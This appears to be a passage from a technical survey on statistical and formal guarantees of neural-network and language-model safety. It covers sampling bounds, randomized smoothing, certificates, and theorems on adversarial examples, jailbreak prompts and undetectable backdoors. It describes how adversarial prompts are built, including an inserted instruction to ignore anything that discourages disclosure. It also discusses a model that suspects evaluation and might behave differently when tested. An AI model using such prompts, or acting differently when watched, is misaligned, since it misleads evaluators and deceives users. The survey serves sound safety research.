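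*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes how the Alignment Research Center hopes to use these estimates in training. The plan is to train a model until its estimated rate of catastrophic behaviour is acceptably low. Training could also teach the model to behave badly in ways the estimator misses, so the plan requires an estimator that stays accurate when models are trained against it.

To measure progress, the Alignment Research Center compares its estimates with random sampling. Its "matching sampling principle" is a conjecture that every network has an explanation, roughly as long as its list of weights, that allows an estimator to be at least as accurate as sampling in the same computing time. Accuracy is judged by the average squared error over many randomly chosen questions about the network, because an explanation could otherwise just state the answer to one question.

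The estimator must base its estimate on the network's structure. Suppose that structure suggests an average output of 0, but the network returns 1 on all 100 inputs tested. The estimator should count those 100 outputs as 1 and keep its estimate of 0 for all the rest, because it has no structural explanation for why they would be 1. Sampling would give an estimate close to 1 for the average. If the network does always return 1, the explanation must show why its structure produces that output.

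Nobody needs to understand the explanation, and the estimator does not have to check it. A false explanation can make the estimate wrong, whereas in compact proofs it can only weaken the bound. The Alignment Research Center argues that this risk is acceptable if a program builds the explanation while the network trains, because the estimates could still be accurate on average over the randomness of training. It expects building the explanation to take about as much compute as the training itself.

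### Estimates that beat sampling

The strongest published result so far concerns networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate such a network's average output when its inputs follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). Wilson Wu also led the group-operation study.

The average output of the small network f can be calculated without running it. If x1 and x2 are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1, then x1 − x2 is normal with variance 2. A standard formula gives each ReLU an average output of 0.564, so the average of f is 1.128. In a deeper network, the values after the first ReLUs no longer follow a normal distribution, so the method tracks their means, variances and correlations, along with higher-order statistics that describe how they differ from one. It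 updates these statistics layer by layer and ignores those above a chosen order, which are small in wide random networks.

For networks with 256 units per layer, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling when the network had two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient when it had four. With eight, they began to do worse than sampling at the most detailed setting. These figures are based on counts of arithmetic operations, not running time, most of which went to minor steps that the researchers had not optimised.

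The advantage was largest for rare events. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples require, the method estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 to within 30%. That many samples would usually contain no such event, giving an estimate of 0.

Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, their method needs fewer operations than sampling, by a factor proportional to the network's width. The theorem assumes polynomial activation functions, although the main experiments use ReLUs. It also bounds the average error over random weights, so it gives no guarantee for any particular network. Training makes the weights far from random, and Wu and colleagues list trained networks as a key open problem.

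Some earlier evidence comes from other settings. According to *Low probability estimation*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, methods that use a model's internals had beaten naive sampling before the team turned to simpler random networks. By late 2025, the Alignment Research Center had also made partial progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained. Its *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* reports estimates that compete with sampling on several random mathematical problems, including 3-SAT.

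The Alignment Research Center has since launched a public contest to improve its estimates for random networks. *Returning to ARC* describes the returning executive director's plan to spend six months on methods for finding explanations of neural networks and using those explanations to detect misalignment.

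## Guarantees from sampling

Sampling can support a statistical claim about a model of any size, without any knowledge of its weights. A tester draws cases at random, runs the model on each, counts the failures and calculates limits on the true failure rate.

### The exact binomial interval

If n trials are independent and each fails with probability p, the probability of exactly k failures is

C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k),

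where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of n. The tester knows n and k and wants to find p. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which dates from 1934, gives two limits. The upper limit is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of only 2.5%. The lower limit is the value at which k or more failures would have that probability. For 5 failures in 500 trials, the limits are 0.3% and 2.3%. Whatever the true rate is, the procedure gives an interval that contains it at least 95% of the time. Statisticians call the interval exact because it uses the binomial formula itself instead of a bell-curve approximation, which works badly when failures are rare.

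With no failures, the lower limit is 0 and the formula reduces to (1 − p)^n. A tester who needs only an upper limit sets this equal to 5%, and solving for p gives about 3/n. So 300 clean trials support a failure rate below 1%, and 10,000 support a rate below 0.03%, which still allows up to 300,000 failures in a billion uses. Nazeri and colleagues use the two-sided interval, whose upper limit after n clean trials is about 3.7/n, because half of the permitted 5% error is allotted to the lower limit.

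Random tests can easily miss violations of claim B, that the small network's output is at most 0.9. The violations lie in two corners of the input square and fill 1% of its area, so 100 random tests would miss them all with probability 0.99^100, or 37%. The tester's interval would still be correct, since 100 clean trials only support a violation rate below about 3%, but it would be a mistake to conclude that claim B is true. By contrast, 500 random tests would almost always establish the weaker claim that the output exceeds 0.9 for at most 5% of inputs.

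### What the interval assumes

The trials must be independent, which is easy to get wrong with language models. Wadhwa and colleagues tested how reasoning models answer by drawing 50 chains of thought for each of ten prompts, which gives 500 pairs of prompt and chain. Pairs that share a prompt tend to share its risks, so if the prompt largely determines the outcome, the sample is closer to ten trials than to 500 for a claim about new prompts. Ten trials without a failure only bound the failure rate at 26%.

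The tester must also choose the number of trials in advance. Nazeri and colleagues point out that the interval does not narrow steadily as samples accumulate. After 999 trials without a failure, the one-sided upper limit is 0.30%, and a failure on the next trial raises it to 0.47%. A tester who watches the limit and stops when it looks good will report wrong limits more than 5% of the time. Repeating a test until it passes has the same effect. If the true failure rate is 1%, a series of 300 trials has no failures 5% of the time, but a developer who keeps restarting has an even chance of a clean series within 14 attempts.

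Finally, the oracle has to recognise failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, gives the 3/n rule for drug trials in which no patient had the suspected side effect. It advises readers of such trials to ask how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked for the effect. If an oracle detects only half of harmful responses, 10,000 tests without a detected failure support a failure rate below 0.0006 instead of 0.0003.

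### The limits of reliability testing

Aviation engineers faced the problem of very rare failures long before language models existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a flight-control program that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A program that just meets this requirement would run for an average of ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Running 10,000 copies at once reduces the average time to the first failure to 114 years. The test would have to run about three times that long without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the program meets the requirement.

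Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment to extrapolate how a program improves as programmers remove its bugs. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required level after 23 repairs. But finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years, because each remaining bug causes failures less often than the last.

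Redundancy doesn't avoid the problem either. Suppose a system fails only when two separately written programs both fail. It is far more reliable than one program if their failures are independent, but not if they tend to fail on the same inputs. Butler and Finelli argue that no feasible experiment can confirm independence at such low failure rates. The same objection applies to a language model protected by several filters, since an unusual phrasing may get past all of them.

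Their argument has an exception for systems that receive few inputs and that engineers can test much faster than real time. The following times are for the same ten-hour requirement, at a tenth of a second per test.

| Inputs during use | Expected time to the first failure in testing |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 32 years |
| 1 per day | 1.3 years |
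| 1 per month | 16 days |

*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Developers can run many tests of a language model in parallel, so the number of trials matters more than the years they take. Showing that the rate of harmful responses is below one in a billion would take about three billion responses with no harmful ones among them, and an oracle would have to judge each response correctly.

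Littlewood and Strigini also wrote about this problem in 1993. They reasoned that someone who knows only that a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it only about an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. Stronger confidence requires other evidence, such as a proof or knowledge of how the program works. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, with the caveat that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

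### Randomized smoothing

Random tests can also support a claim about every input near a given one, if the developer changes the model. Randomized smoothing does this for local robustness by building a new classifier g from an ordinary classifier f. To classify an image, g adds random noise to many copies of it, runs f on each copy and returns the most common label. The noise in each pixel value follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

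Suppose f labels a share p of all possible noisy copies "dog", with p above one half. An attacker who shifts the image also shifts its noisy copies, and some of them may get a different label. The share labelled "dog" falls fastest if f has a flat boundary, with "dog" on one side and every other label on the other. In that case the image lies at a distance

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

from the boundary. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable stays below with probability p, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. If the attacker moves the image straight towards the boundary by this distance, exactly half the copies are still "dog". For any other classifier with the same p, the share falls no faster. The smoothed classifier g therefore answers "dog" for every image closer than R, however complicated f is.

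With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or 1.16. This is a straight-line distance across all the pixel values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values between 0 and 1, so an attacker could change every value by about 0.02 (5/255), or change a single value from 0 to 1, without changing g's answer.

For a large network, p has to be estimated by sampling. If f labels 688 out of 688 noisy copies "dog", then p is at least 0.99 with 99.9% confidence. The largest radius that can be guaranteed grows slowly with the number of copies. At the same confidence and σ = 0.5, it is 1.9 with 100,000 copies and 2.2 with a million.

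The method uses only f's outputs, so it works on networks far too large for bound propagation. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, applied it to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Their smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5.

The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier g. A developer who runs the base classifier f once on each image, without noise, gets no guarantee, because a tiny change to the image may change f's answer. Using g means running f on many noisy copies of the image for every prediction. Even then, g's exact answer depends on all possible noisy copies, so the program can only estimate that answer from a vote and should decline to answer if the vote is close. A larger σ can give a larger radius, but the added noise hides detail and usually makes the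 classifier less accurate.

A certificate from smoothing can be false, unlike one from a sound verifier. Someone who certifies 10,000 images at 99.9% confidence should expect up to ten false certificates and won't know which ones they are.

### Conformal prediction and generalization bounds

Conformal prediction also treats the model as a black box, but its guarantee is about a set of answers instead of a single one. Suppose a developer has 99 labelled images not used in training. For each image, the developer calculates a score that is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability, then finds the 90th smallest score. For a new image, the program returns every label whose score is no higher than that value.

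The set contains the correct label with a probability of at least 90%. This follows from the order of the scores alone. If the new image comes from the same source as the 99 others, its correct label's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 (ignoring ties), so it has a 90% probability of being among the lowest 90. The guarantee holds even for a poor model, but the sets will be large and may be useless.

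The 90% is an average over all images and over the choice of the 99 calibration images, so the method can reach it while failing for one group. For example, if 95% of the questions users ask a chatbot are in English, the method could cover 94% of the English questions and only 14% of the others and still reach 90% overall. A developer can calibrate each group separately, but this requires enough labelled examples from every group that matters.

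Generalization bounds deal with another problem, that developers often judge a model on data they used to choose it. Suppose they test 100 versions of a model on the same 10,000 cases and release one that made no errors. One of 100 versions is more likely to have a lucky clean run than a version chosen in advance. A bound that holds for all N versions at once, again with 95% confidence, is

failure rate < (ln N + 3)/n.

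For 100 versions, ln N is 4.6, so the limit rises from 0.0003 to about 0.0008.

Training is also a choice between versions, but N is enormous. A model with 124 million weights of 16 bits each has about two billion bits, and every setting of those bits is a possible result. Even if the model made no errors on a million training examples, the formula would give an upper limit of about 1,400 on its failure rate, which is uninformative because no rate can exceed 1. If the developers could compress the model to 10,000 bits, using a code fixed before they saw the data, the limit would be 0.7%. Researchers have therefore obtained informative bounds for large networks mainly by compressing them or by restricting how training may change them. A developer with fresh test data can usually get a much tighter limit from the binomial interval.

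### Certificates for language models

Wadhwa and colleagues used the Clopper–Pearson confidence interval to extend BEAVER's results on single prompts to large sets of prompts. For each task, they checked 300 prompts sampled at random from a larger collection, which pairs each request with many adversarial contexts (system prompts that push the model to misbehave). They used the interval to calculate a lower limit on the risky share of the whole collection from the number of sampled prompts that BEAVER proved risky, meaning that the model gives unacceptable responses to them more than 10% of the time.

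| Model | Privacy: risky share of prompts | Code: risky share of prompts | Toxicity: risky share of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | at least 45% | at least 29% | at least 13% |
| Gemma-3-12B | at least 42% | at least 33% | at least 90% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | at least 48% | at least 34% | at least 83% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | at least 46% | at least 27% | at least 25% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | at least 44% | at least 45% | at least 89% |

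Each figure is the lower end of a 95% interval, rounded down. On the privacy task, at least 42% of the adversarial contexts are therefore risky for each model. The 95% confidence applies to each model separately. The 99% intervals are safer for a claim about all five models at once, because their lower ends are all valid simultaneously with at least 97.5% confidence. The lowest of these for the privacy task is 40.8%.

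These results can prove that risk is common but not that it is rare, because the count treats prompts that BEAVER left unresolved as not risky. For Qwen3-30B-A3B on the toxicity task, the published interval's upper end of 37% limits only the share of prompts that BEAVER can prove risky. Counting the 133 unresolved prompts as risky too gives an upper limit of about 80% on the true share of risky prompts.

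The 42% also depends on the collection of prompts. All the privacy contexts come from one template, which describes the model as an assistant that repairs damaged database records. A program varied the template by inserting up to 20 extra instructions at random, such as an order to ignore anything that discourages disclosure. The figure therefore covers variations on a single trick, and another trick might work more or less often. The collection has only 10,000 prompts, so at the average speed that Wadhwa and colleagues report, BEAVER could check them all in a little over an hour per model, which would eliminate the sampling error.

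A test with BEAVER checked whether a reasoning model's answer follows from the chain of thought before it. The test used chains from two models on the code task, keeping only those whose draft code passed the oracle. BEAVER proved the answer risky after 22% of these chains for one model and 49% for the other. In the cases inspected, the draft had stopped before the insecure line, so the answer did not contradict it. Still, someone who judged safety by reading the chain would have missed the risk.

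Other certificates protect against an attacker who alters the prompt. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) covers attacks that add tokens to the end of a harmful request to get it past a filter. The defence runs the filter on the prompt as received, then again with the last token removed, the last two removed, and so on up to 20. If the attacker added at most 20 tokens, one of these 21 versions is the original request. The system refuses if the filter flags any version, so an attacked request gets through only if the filter would also have missed the original. A tester can therefore measure the filter on ordinary harmful requests, and the resulting limit on its miss rate also holds for every attack of this kind. The defence requires 21 filter runs per prompt and refuses more harmless requests, since any version can trigger a false alarm.

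### When the trials do not resemble use

A binomial interval applies only to the distribution that the tester sampled. Suppose a tester draws both inputs of the small network uniformly and correctly finds that about 1% of pairs give an output above 0.9. If a faulty sensor later holds x2 at 0, the output equals x1 and exceeds 0.9 in 10% of cases, even though the network and the specification have not changed.

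Use can drift from what was tested as people find new tasks for a model, write in other languages, or connect it to tools that did not exist during testing. Some industrial software has a maintenance mode that never appears in records of normal operation, so years of clean records provide no evidence about it. Without a known limit on this drift, the test result sets no limit on the failure rate in use. If, say, no case becomes more than ten times as likely as it was in testing, the failure rate can rise by at most a factor of ten, so 10,000 clean trials would still support a weaker limit of 0.003. Any such factor is hard to justify for free text.

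Attackers deliberately change the distribution of prompts. If one prompt in a million makes a model reveal a password, a test of 10,000 random prompts will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time and share it with others. Attackers can also repeat a prompt. If a model gives a harmful response to a certain request once in 1,000 times on average, someone who asks 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting one. For these cases, a developer needs a claim about the worst prompt or about many attempts, which an average over ordinary prompts does not support.

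A model can also break the assumption that trials represent ordinary use, by behaving differently when it recognises a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has found that this is a practical concern. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) covers a pre-release evaluation in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an evaluation in 96% of cases. This does not show that the model changed its behaviour, but it means that the trials mostly sampled the model in a state that may be much less common in ordinary use.

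The effect on a binomial limit could be large. For example, a model might misbehave in 1% of cases when it does not suspect a test and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 96% of trials, it will misbehave in 0.04% of all trials. A tester who runs 10,000 trials would see about four failures and report, with 95% confidence, a rate below 0.1%. If the model rarely suspects a test in ordinary use, the true rate there is close to 1%, more than ten times the reported limit. Running more trials of the same kind would bring the estimate closer to 0.04% and make the tester more confident in it.

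## Existence and impossibility theorems

Mathematicians can prove that something exists without finding it. The small network f is continuous, meaning that its output never jumps, and its inputs fill a square that includes its edges. By the extreme value theorem, every continuous function on such a region reaches a maximum, so f has a largest output. The same holds for a ReLU network with a billion weights. But the theorem gives neither the value of the maximum nor the inputs that produce it, so it cannot settle claim A (f is at most 1.5) or claim B (f is at most 0.9). The theorem's conditions also matter, because if both inputs had to be strictly between 0 and 1, f would get arbitrarily close to 1 without reaching it and would have no maximum.

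Some existence proofs also provide a search method. One is the earlier argument that blending a picture of a dog into one of a cat must produce two almost identical pictures with different labels. To find such a pair, a program can classify the picture halfway between the two, keep a half of the blend whose end pictures have different labels, and repeat. After 20 rounds, the end pictures are about a million times closer together than the original two.

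### Averages that settle a claim about one model

A non-constructive argument can also settle a claim about particular weights. If the average of f over the square were above 0.9, f would have to exceed 0.9 somewhere, and claim B would be false. The average is only 1/3, but raising f to a high power makes the largest outputs dominate the average. By integration, the average of f^100 is 2/(101 × 102), or about 0.00019. If claim B were true, f^100 would never exceed 0.9^100, or about 0.00003, and neither would its average. Claim B is therefore false, although the calculation does not identify any input that violates it.

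When the set of inputs is finite, a proved bound on the violation rate can settle a universal claim. If all 65,536 pairs of 8-bit inputs have equal weight, the violation rate must be a multiple of 1/65,536. A proof that the rate is below 1/65,536 therefore shows that there are no violations, even if nobody has run the network on any of the pairs. If the rate is instead proved to be above 0, at least one violation must exist, though it may not have been found.

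Such a proof has to come from calculation. About 197,000 random trials without a failure would support a failure rate below 1/65,536 with 95% confidence, but that takes three times as many runs as checking every pair and still isn't a proof. The precision needed also grows with the number of cases. There are 10^50 prompts of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, so even with a proof that fewer than one in a billion leads to a harmful response, up to 10^41 prompts could still produce one.

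For real-valued inputs, a limit on how fast the output can change plays the same role. If f reached 1 at some point, it would exceed 0.9 everywhere within a total change of 0.1 from that point, because f never changes by more than the total change in its inputs. This region is smallest when the point is a corner, where it covers 0.5% of the square. A proof that f exceeds 0.9 on less than 0.5% of the square would show that f never reaches 1. In fact, f exceeds 0.9 on 1% of the square and does reach 1. For a network with 3,072 inputs and the same limit on its rate of change, the corresponding corner fills less than 10^−12,000 of the space, so an average over images would need roughly that precision to rule out a single bad one.

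### Theorems that a good network exists

Other theorems concern whole classes of networks instead of particular weights. The best known is the universal approximation theorem of 1989. For any continuous function on a closed, bounded region, and any error δ above zero, there is a network with one hidden layer that stays within δ of the function everywhere on that region. If ideal behaviour could be written as such a function, some network would approximate it as closely as desired. The same is true of harmful behaviour, so the theorem gives no reason to expect that networks will be safe.

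It also leaves open whether anyone could prove that the good network is good. Consider a function that is 1 for inputs below 0, is 0 for inputs above 1, and falls in a straight line between them. Two ReLU networks that compute it exactly are

- ReLU(1 − x) − ReLU(−x)
- 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x)).

For x between −1 and 1, interval propagation bounds the first network's output between −1 and 2. For the second network, it gives the exact range, 0 to 1. A proof method that needs little compute may therefore work for one network and fail for another that computes the same function.

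Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) proved in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* that for any continuous function and any δ, there is a ReLU network whose interval bounds over every box of inputs are within δ of the function's true minimum and maximum over that box. They build the network by cutting the function into thin horizontal slices and approximating each slice with small bumps placed on a grid. A clipping step keeps the interval bounds for each slice between 0 and its full height. Only four slices can then add to the error, two near the lower bound and two near the upper one.

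The construction is far too large to use on images. A grid that divides each of a colour photograph's 3,072 values into just two parts has more than 10^924 cells. In *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020) extended the theorem to most common activation functions and asked whether a more efficient construction could exist. They considered networks whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. Estimating the range of such a network to within 0.5 is trivial, because 0.5 is always an acceptable answer for both ends. They proved that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient general method can guarantee any smaller error. An efficient way to build networks with accurate interval bounds would provide such a method, so under the same assumption it cannot exist, even for a developer who already has a robust network and only wants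 a version that is easy to verify.

These theorems assume exact real arithmetic, and some of the proofs need weights too large for a computer to store. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves a stronger version for the rounded numbers that computers use. For any target function on inputs between −1 and 1, there is a floating-point network whose interval bounds exactly match the rounded function's minimum and maximum. The result holds even without activation functions. In real arithmetic, a network without them could compute only weighted sums plus a constant, but rounding is nonlinear, and the construction uses that nonlinearity. It follows that if a robust classifier exists, some floating-point network makes exactly the same predictions and can be proved robust with interval bounds.

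These theorems don't predict what training will find. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps, which may never lead to good weights even if they exist. Baader and colleagues conclude that if developers fail to find an accurate network that is easy to certify, either the network was too small or the training failed. Developers still usually fail. According to Hwang and colleagues, ordinary networks exceed 99% accuracy on CIFAR-10, whereas the best provably robust ones achieve less than 63%. The best classifier in the 2026 competition did only slightly better, with a certified accuracy of 66%.

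### What interval proofs cannot do

The three researchers behind the certified theorem also proved a limit that seems to contradict it. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, considered a classifier with one input and three labelled points: −2 is negative, 0 is positive and 2 is negative. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so a perfect classifier would keep each label the same for all changes smaller than 1. A simple network does this:

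g(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

The network 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) outputs 1 − |x|, which is positive for x between −1 and 1 and negative outside that range. If x can change by up to r from 0, interval propagation bounds the two ReLUs separately and gives a lower bound of 1 − 2r. The proof that the output is positive therefore fails once r reaches 0.5, even though the output stays positive for any r below 1.

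Mirman and colleagues proved that no ReLU network of any size or shape avoids this problem completely. A perfect classifier must output exactly 0 at −1 and 1, where the label changes. Whenever a network gives the same output at two such points, the bounds from interval propagation also include that output on some smaller interval strictly between them. The bounds on that smaller interval therefore include 0, although the true output there is always positive.

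The two theorems are compatible because the existence theorem allows an error δ. Applied to 1 − |x| with δ = 0.01, it guarantees a network whose lower bound is at least 0.99 − r, so interval propagation can prove the label of the point x = 0 for every radius r below 0.99. A smaller δ would move this limit closer to 1, but no single network can cover every r below 1. The remaining hundredth would not matter to most developers, so this impossibility theorem explains little of the gap in certified accuracy.

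The same paper proves a stricter limit that applies only to networks with one hidden layer. Suppose the labelled points are 2 apart and alternate between positive and negative. If an interval proof has to cover changes of up to α around each point, it cannot succeed for any such network when there are 2/α + 5 points or more (rounding 2/α up). For α = 0.5, nine points are too many. Interval proofs are therefore not always possible with one hidden layer, even though one hidden layer is enough to approximate any continuous function.

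Both limits apply only to interval propagation. A zonotope or a single split at x = 0 gives exact bounds for g. Relaxations that treat several ReLUs jointly are also incomplete, and Mao and colleagues proved that the resulting error can be arbitrarily large. They also found that, instead of splitting the input region, adding a moderate number of specially designed ReLUs can make the bounds exact without changing the network's function.

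### Are adversarial examples inevitable?

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. Researchers have repeatedly broken proposed defences, so Shafahi, Huang and colleagues looked for limits that apply to every classifier, however it was trained (*Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, 2018).

The argument relies on the fact that, in many dimensions, any set that fills at least half of a sphere is close to nearly every other point on it. On a sphere of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, all but about one point in seven million are within 0.1 of the set. If a classifier labels at most half of the sphere "dog", the other labels fill at least half, so nearly every "dog" point is close to a point with another label.

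Images fill a cube rather than a sphere, since each pixel value lies between 0 and 1. For the cube, Shafahi and colleagues proved that a random image from a class is either misclassified or has an adversarial example within a straight-line distance ε, with a probability of at least

1 − U × e^(−2πε²) / (2πε).

Here U is the peak density of the class, which is 1 if its images are spread evenly over the cube and larger if they are concentrated. The classifier must also give that class's label to at most half of the cube. With U = 1 and ε = 1, the probability is at least 99.97%. For an image with 3,072 values, a distance of 1 means changing each value by about 0.018, which is hard to see.

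Real photographs are far from evenly spread over the cube, because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar and most of the cube looks like static. This greatly weakens the guarantee. If a class is spread evenly over a smaller cube in which each value covers only half its range, then U is 2^3072, and the formula gives a positive probability only once ε exceeds about 18. That is like changing every value by 0.33, which anyone would notice. The theorem still holds for such a class, but it no longer implies that small changes will fool a classifier.

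The theorem also requires the classifier to label every point, so it may not apply to one that can answer "I don't know", although an attacker could then push images into that category. On the cube, the guarantee is weak for attacks that limit the largest change to any one value, the limit most verification benchmarks use to define local robustness.

Shafahi and colleagues also tested whether large images are more fragile just because they have more pixels. They enlarged pictures of handwritten digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical ones. They proved that doubling the width and height doubles the distance needed to fool every classifier, and the distances between the pictures double too. In experiments, attacks worked far better on CIFAR-10 photographs than on enlarged digits with almost the same number of values. They suspect that the variety of the images matters more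 than their size. They call the question in their title "ill-posed" because the answer depends on the data, the attacker and the measure of distance.

*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) shows that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has nearly all its probability in a tiny part of the input space, with a volume that shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. This condition is not enough, because two classes might be concentrated in the same place. A robust classifier exists if the classes are concentrated in well-separated regions. Natural images may be of this kind, since human vision copes well with small changes to them.

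Their positive theorem is also an existence theorem and does not in general show how to construct the classifier. Nobody knows the exact distribution of natural images, so neither theorem settles the question for photographs. Results about trained networks would be more informative, but these are narrower. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) lists two earlier proofs that adversarial examples exist in trained networks, both for networks with only two layers.

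### Prompts that bring out bad behaviour

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved a similar theorem for language models. They treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text, one well behaved and one badly behaved, and write the probability of any text as

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊,

where α is the weight of the bad source. Safety training may make α very small. The theorem states that if α is above zero and the two sources are different enough, some prompt makes the model behave almost as badly as the bad source does on its own.

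The prompt works by providing evidence that the text comes from the bad source. Suppose α is one in a million and each sentence in the prompt is twice as likely to come from the bad source as from the other one. Each sentence then doubles the odds of the bad source, so 20 sentences raise them from one in a million to about even, and 30 raise them to about 1,000 to 1. If α were one in a billion, the attacker would need only ten more sentences. The proof describes how to build the prompt from text typical of the bad source, and Wolf and colleagues used this method to misalign LLaMA models. Under a further assumption, they also proved that a developer's fixed instructions at the start of a conversation lengthen the prompt an attacker needs but do not prevent the attack.

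The theorem covers only models with a persistently bad source that a prompt can favour, so the common summary, "any behaviour a model can show, some prompt can bring out", is too broad. For example, a model might ignore its prompt and write a rude sentence one time in a thousand. Rudeness then has a probability above zero, but no prompt can make it more frequent. The theorem does not cover this model because it has no persistently rude source. The theorem also requires the sources to be "different enough", which means that each new sentence from the bad source must, on average, provide at least a fixed amount of evidence that the text comes from that source, however long the text already is. The fact that a softmax gives every sentence some probability does not show that a model meets this condition.

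The theorem also sets no limit on the length of the prompt. A real model accepts a limited number of tokens, and a filter might block a long series of harmful sentences before it reaches the model. Wolf and colleagues measured how different the sources are in LLaMA models, and applying the theorem to another model would first require a similar measurement.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest developer can give a model some behaviours that no efficient test can detect.

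### Rice's theorem

The broadest impossibility theorem used in debates about AI safety is Rice's theorem. In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

The proof uses Alan Turing's result that no algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. Suppose somebody had a perfect checker for the property "never prints the password". To find out whether a program Q stops on an input w, they could write a new program that runs Q on w without showing its output, then prints the password. The new program prints the password exactly when Q stops on w, so the checker would solve the halting problem and therefore cannot exist.

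Rice's theorem is about a single method that must give the right answer for every program, including programs with unlimited time and memory. It does not rule out proving a property of one particular program, or building a sound verifier that sometimes answers "unknown".

A fixed network on bounded inputs is a much easier case. It performs the same number of operations on every input, so it always halts and the halting problem does not arise. If its inputs are 8-bit numbers, a computer can in principle check them all. For real-valued inputs, a complete verifier can determine whether a ReLU network satisfies a linear specification throughout a whole region. Claim A has several proofs, and Rice's theorem does not conflict with any of them. The practical obstacle is the amount of computation, which Rice's theorem does not address.

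A language model that writes and runs its own programs, with no fixed limit on time or memory, is closer to the theorem's setting. No general method can predict what all such programs will do. But developers can choose a design that makes some properties easy to prove. For example, if the computer that runs the programs has no network connection, none of them can send an email.

### Theorems about general AI

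Some researchers have used similar arguments to claim that artificial general intelligence (AGI) cannot be safe, or that nobody could verify its safety. In both of the following cases, the conclusion depends heavily on the definitions.

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* that no system can be safe, trusted and an AGI at once. They call a system safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know", and trusted if people assume it is safe. They call it an AGI if it has some chance of solving each problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

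The simplest version of the proof concerns a system A that judges whether programs always stop. It uses a program that contains a copy of A and does the following:

1. Run A on this program's own code.
2. If A answers "it always stops", loop forever.
3. Otherwise, stop.

If A answered "it always stops", the program would loop and the answer would be false. A safe system therefore never gives this answer, so the program always stops. A person who assumes that A is safe can prove this by the same reasoning, but A can never give that answer. Adding this fact to A creates a new system, and a new program built around that system causes the same problem.

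Panigrahy and Sharan give versions of the impossibility result for planning, for finding paths through a network, and for systems that state probabilities. In a time-limited version, for any number of steps T, there is a program with a short proof that it does not stop within T steps, but a safe system needs almost T steps to confirm this. The result therefore doesn't depend on unlimited computation.

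The theorem is correct, but we can conclude little from it about whether advanced AI would be dangerous. Under its definitions, a system that answered every other question correctly but said "don't know" about this one program would not count as an AGI, and a system that never made a false claim would count as safe even if it helped someone build a weapon. Panigrahy and Sharan note that a system that is not an AGI in this sense could still solve a vast number of useful problems, and that practical deployments may rely on looser definitions.

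Gumbau Mezquita (June 2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that verifiably safe AGI is impossible in principle. He assumes that an AGI can run any program and modify itself without restriction. For unlimited inputs, Rice's theorem then rules out a universal verifier. Melo and colleagues had suggested in 2025 that building AI only from machines guaranteed to stop would avoid this problem. Gumbau Mezquita replies with Trakhtenbrot's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary logical statement holds in every finite structure. A verifier might check one finite machine, but no general method could cover all possible finite machines.

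He accepts that exhaustive search can check a fixed, finite system, though it is often far too slow. This applies to every model a company has released, as long as its weights, software, and limits on input and output stay fixed. The main dispute is therefore about systems that change themselves.

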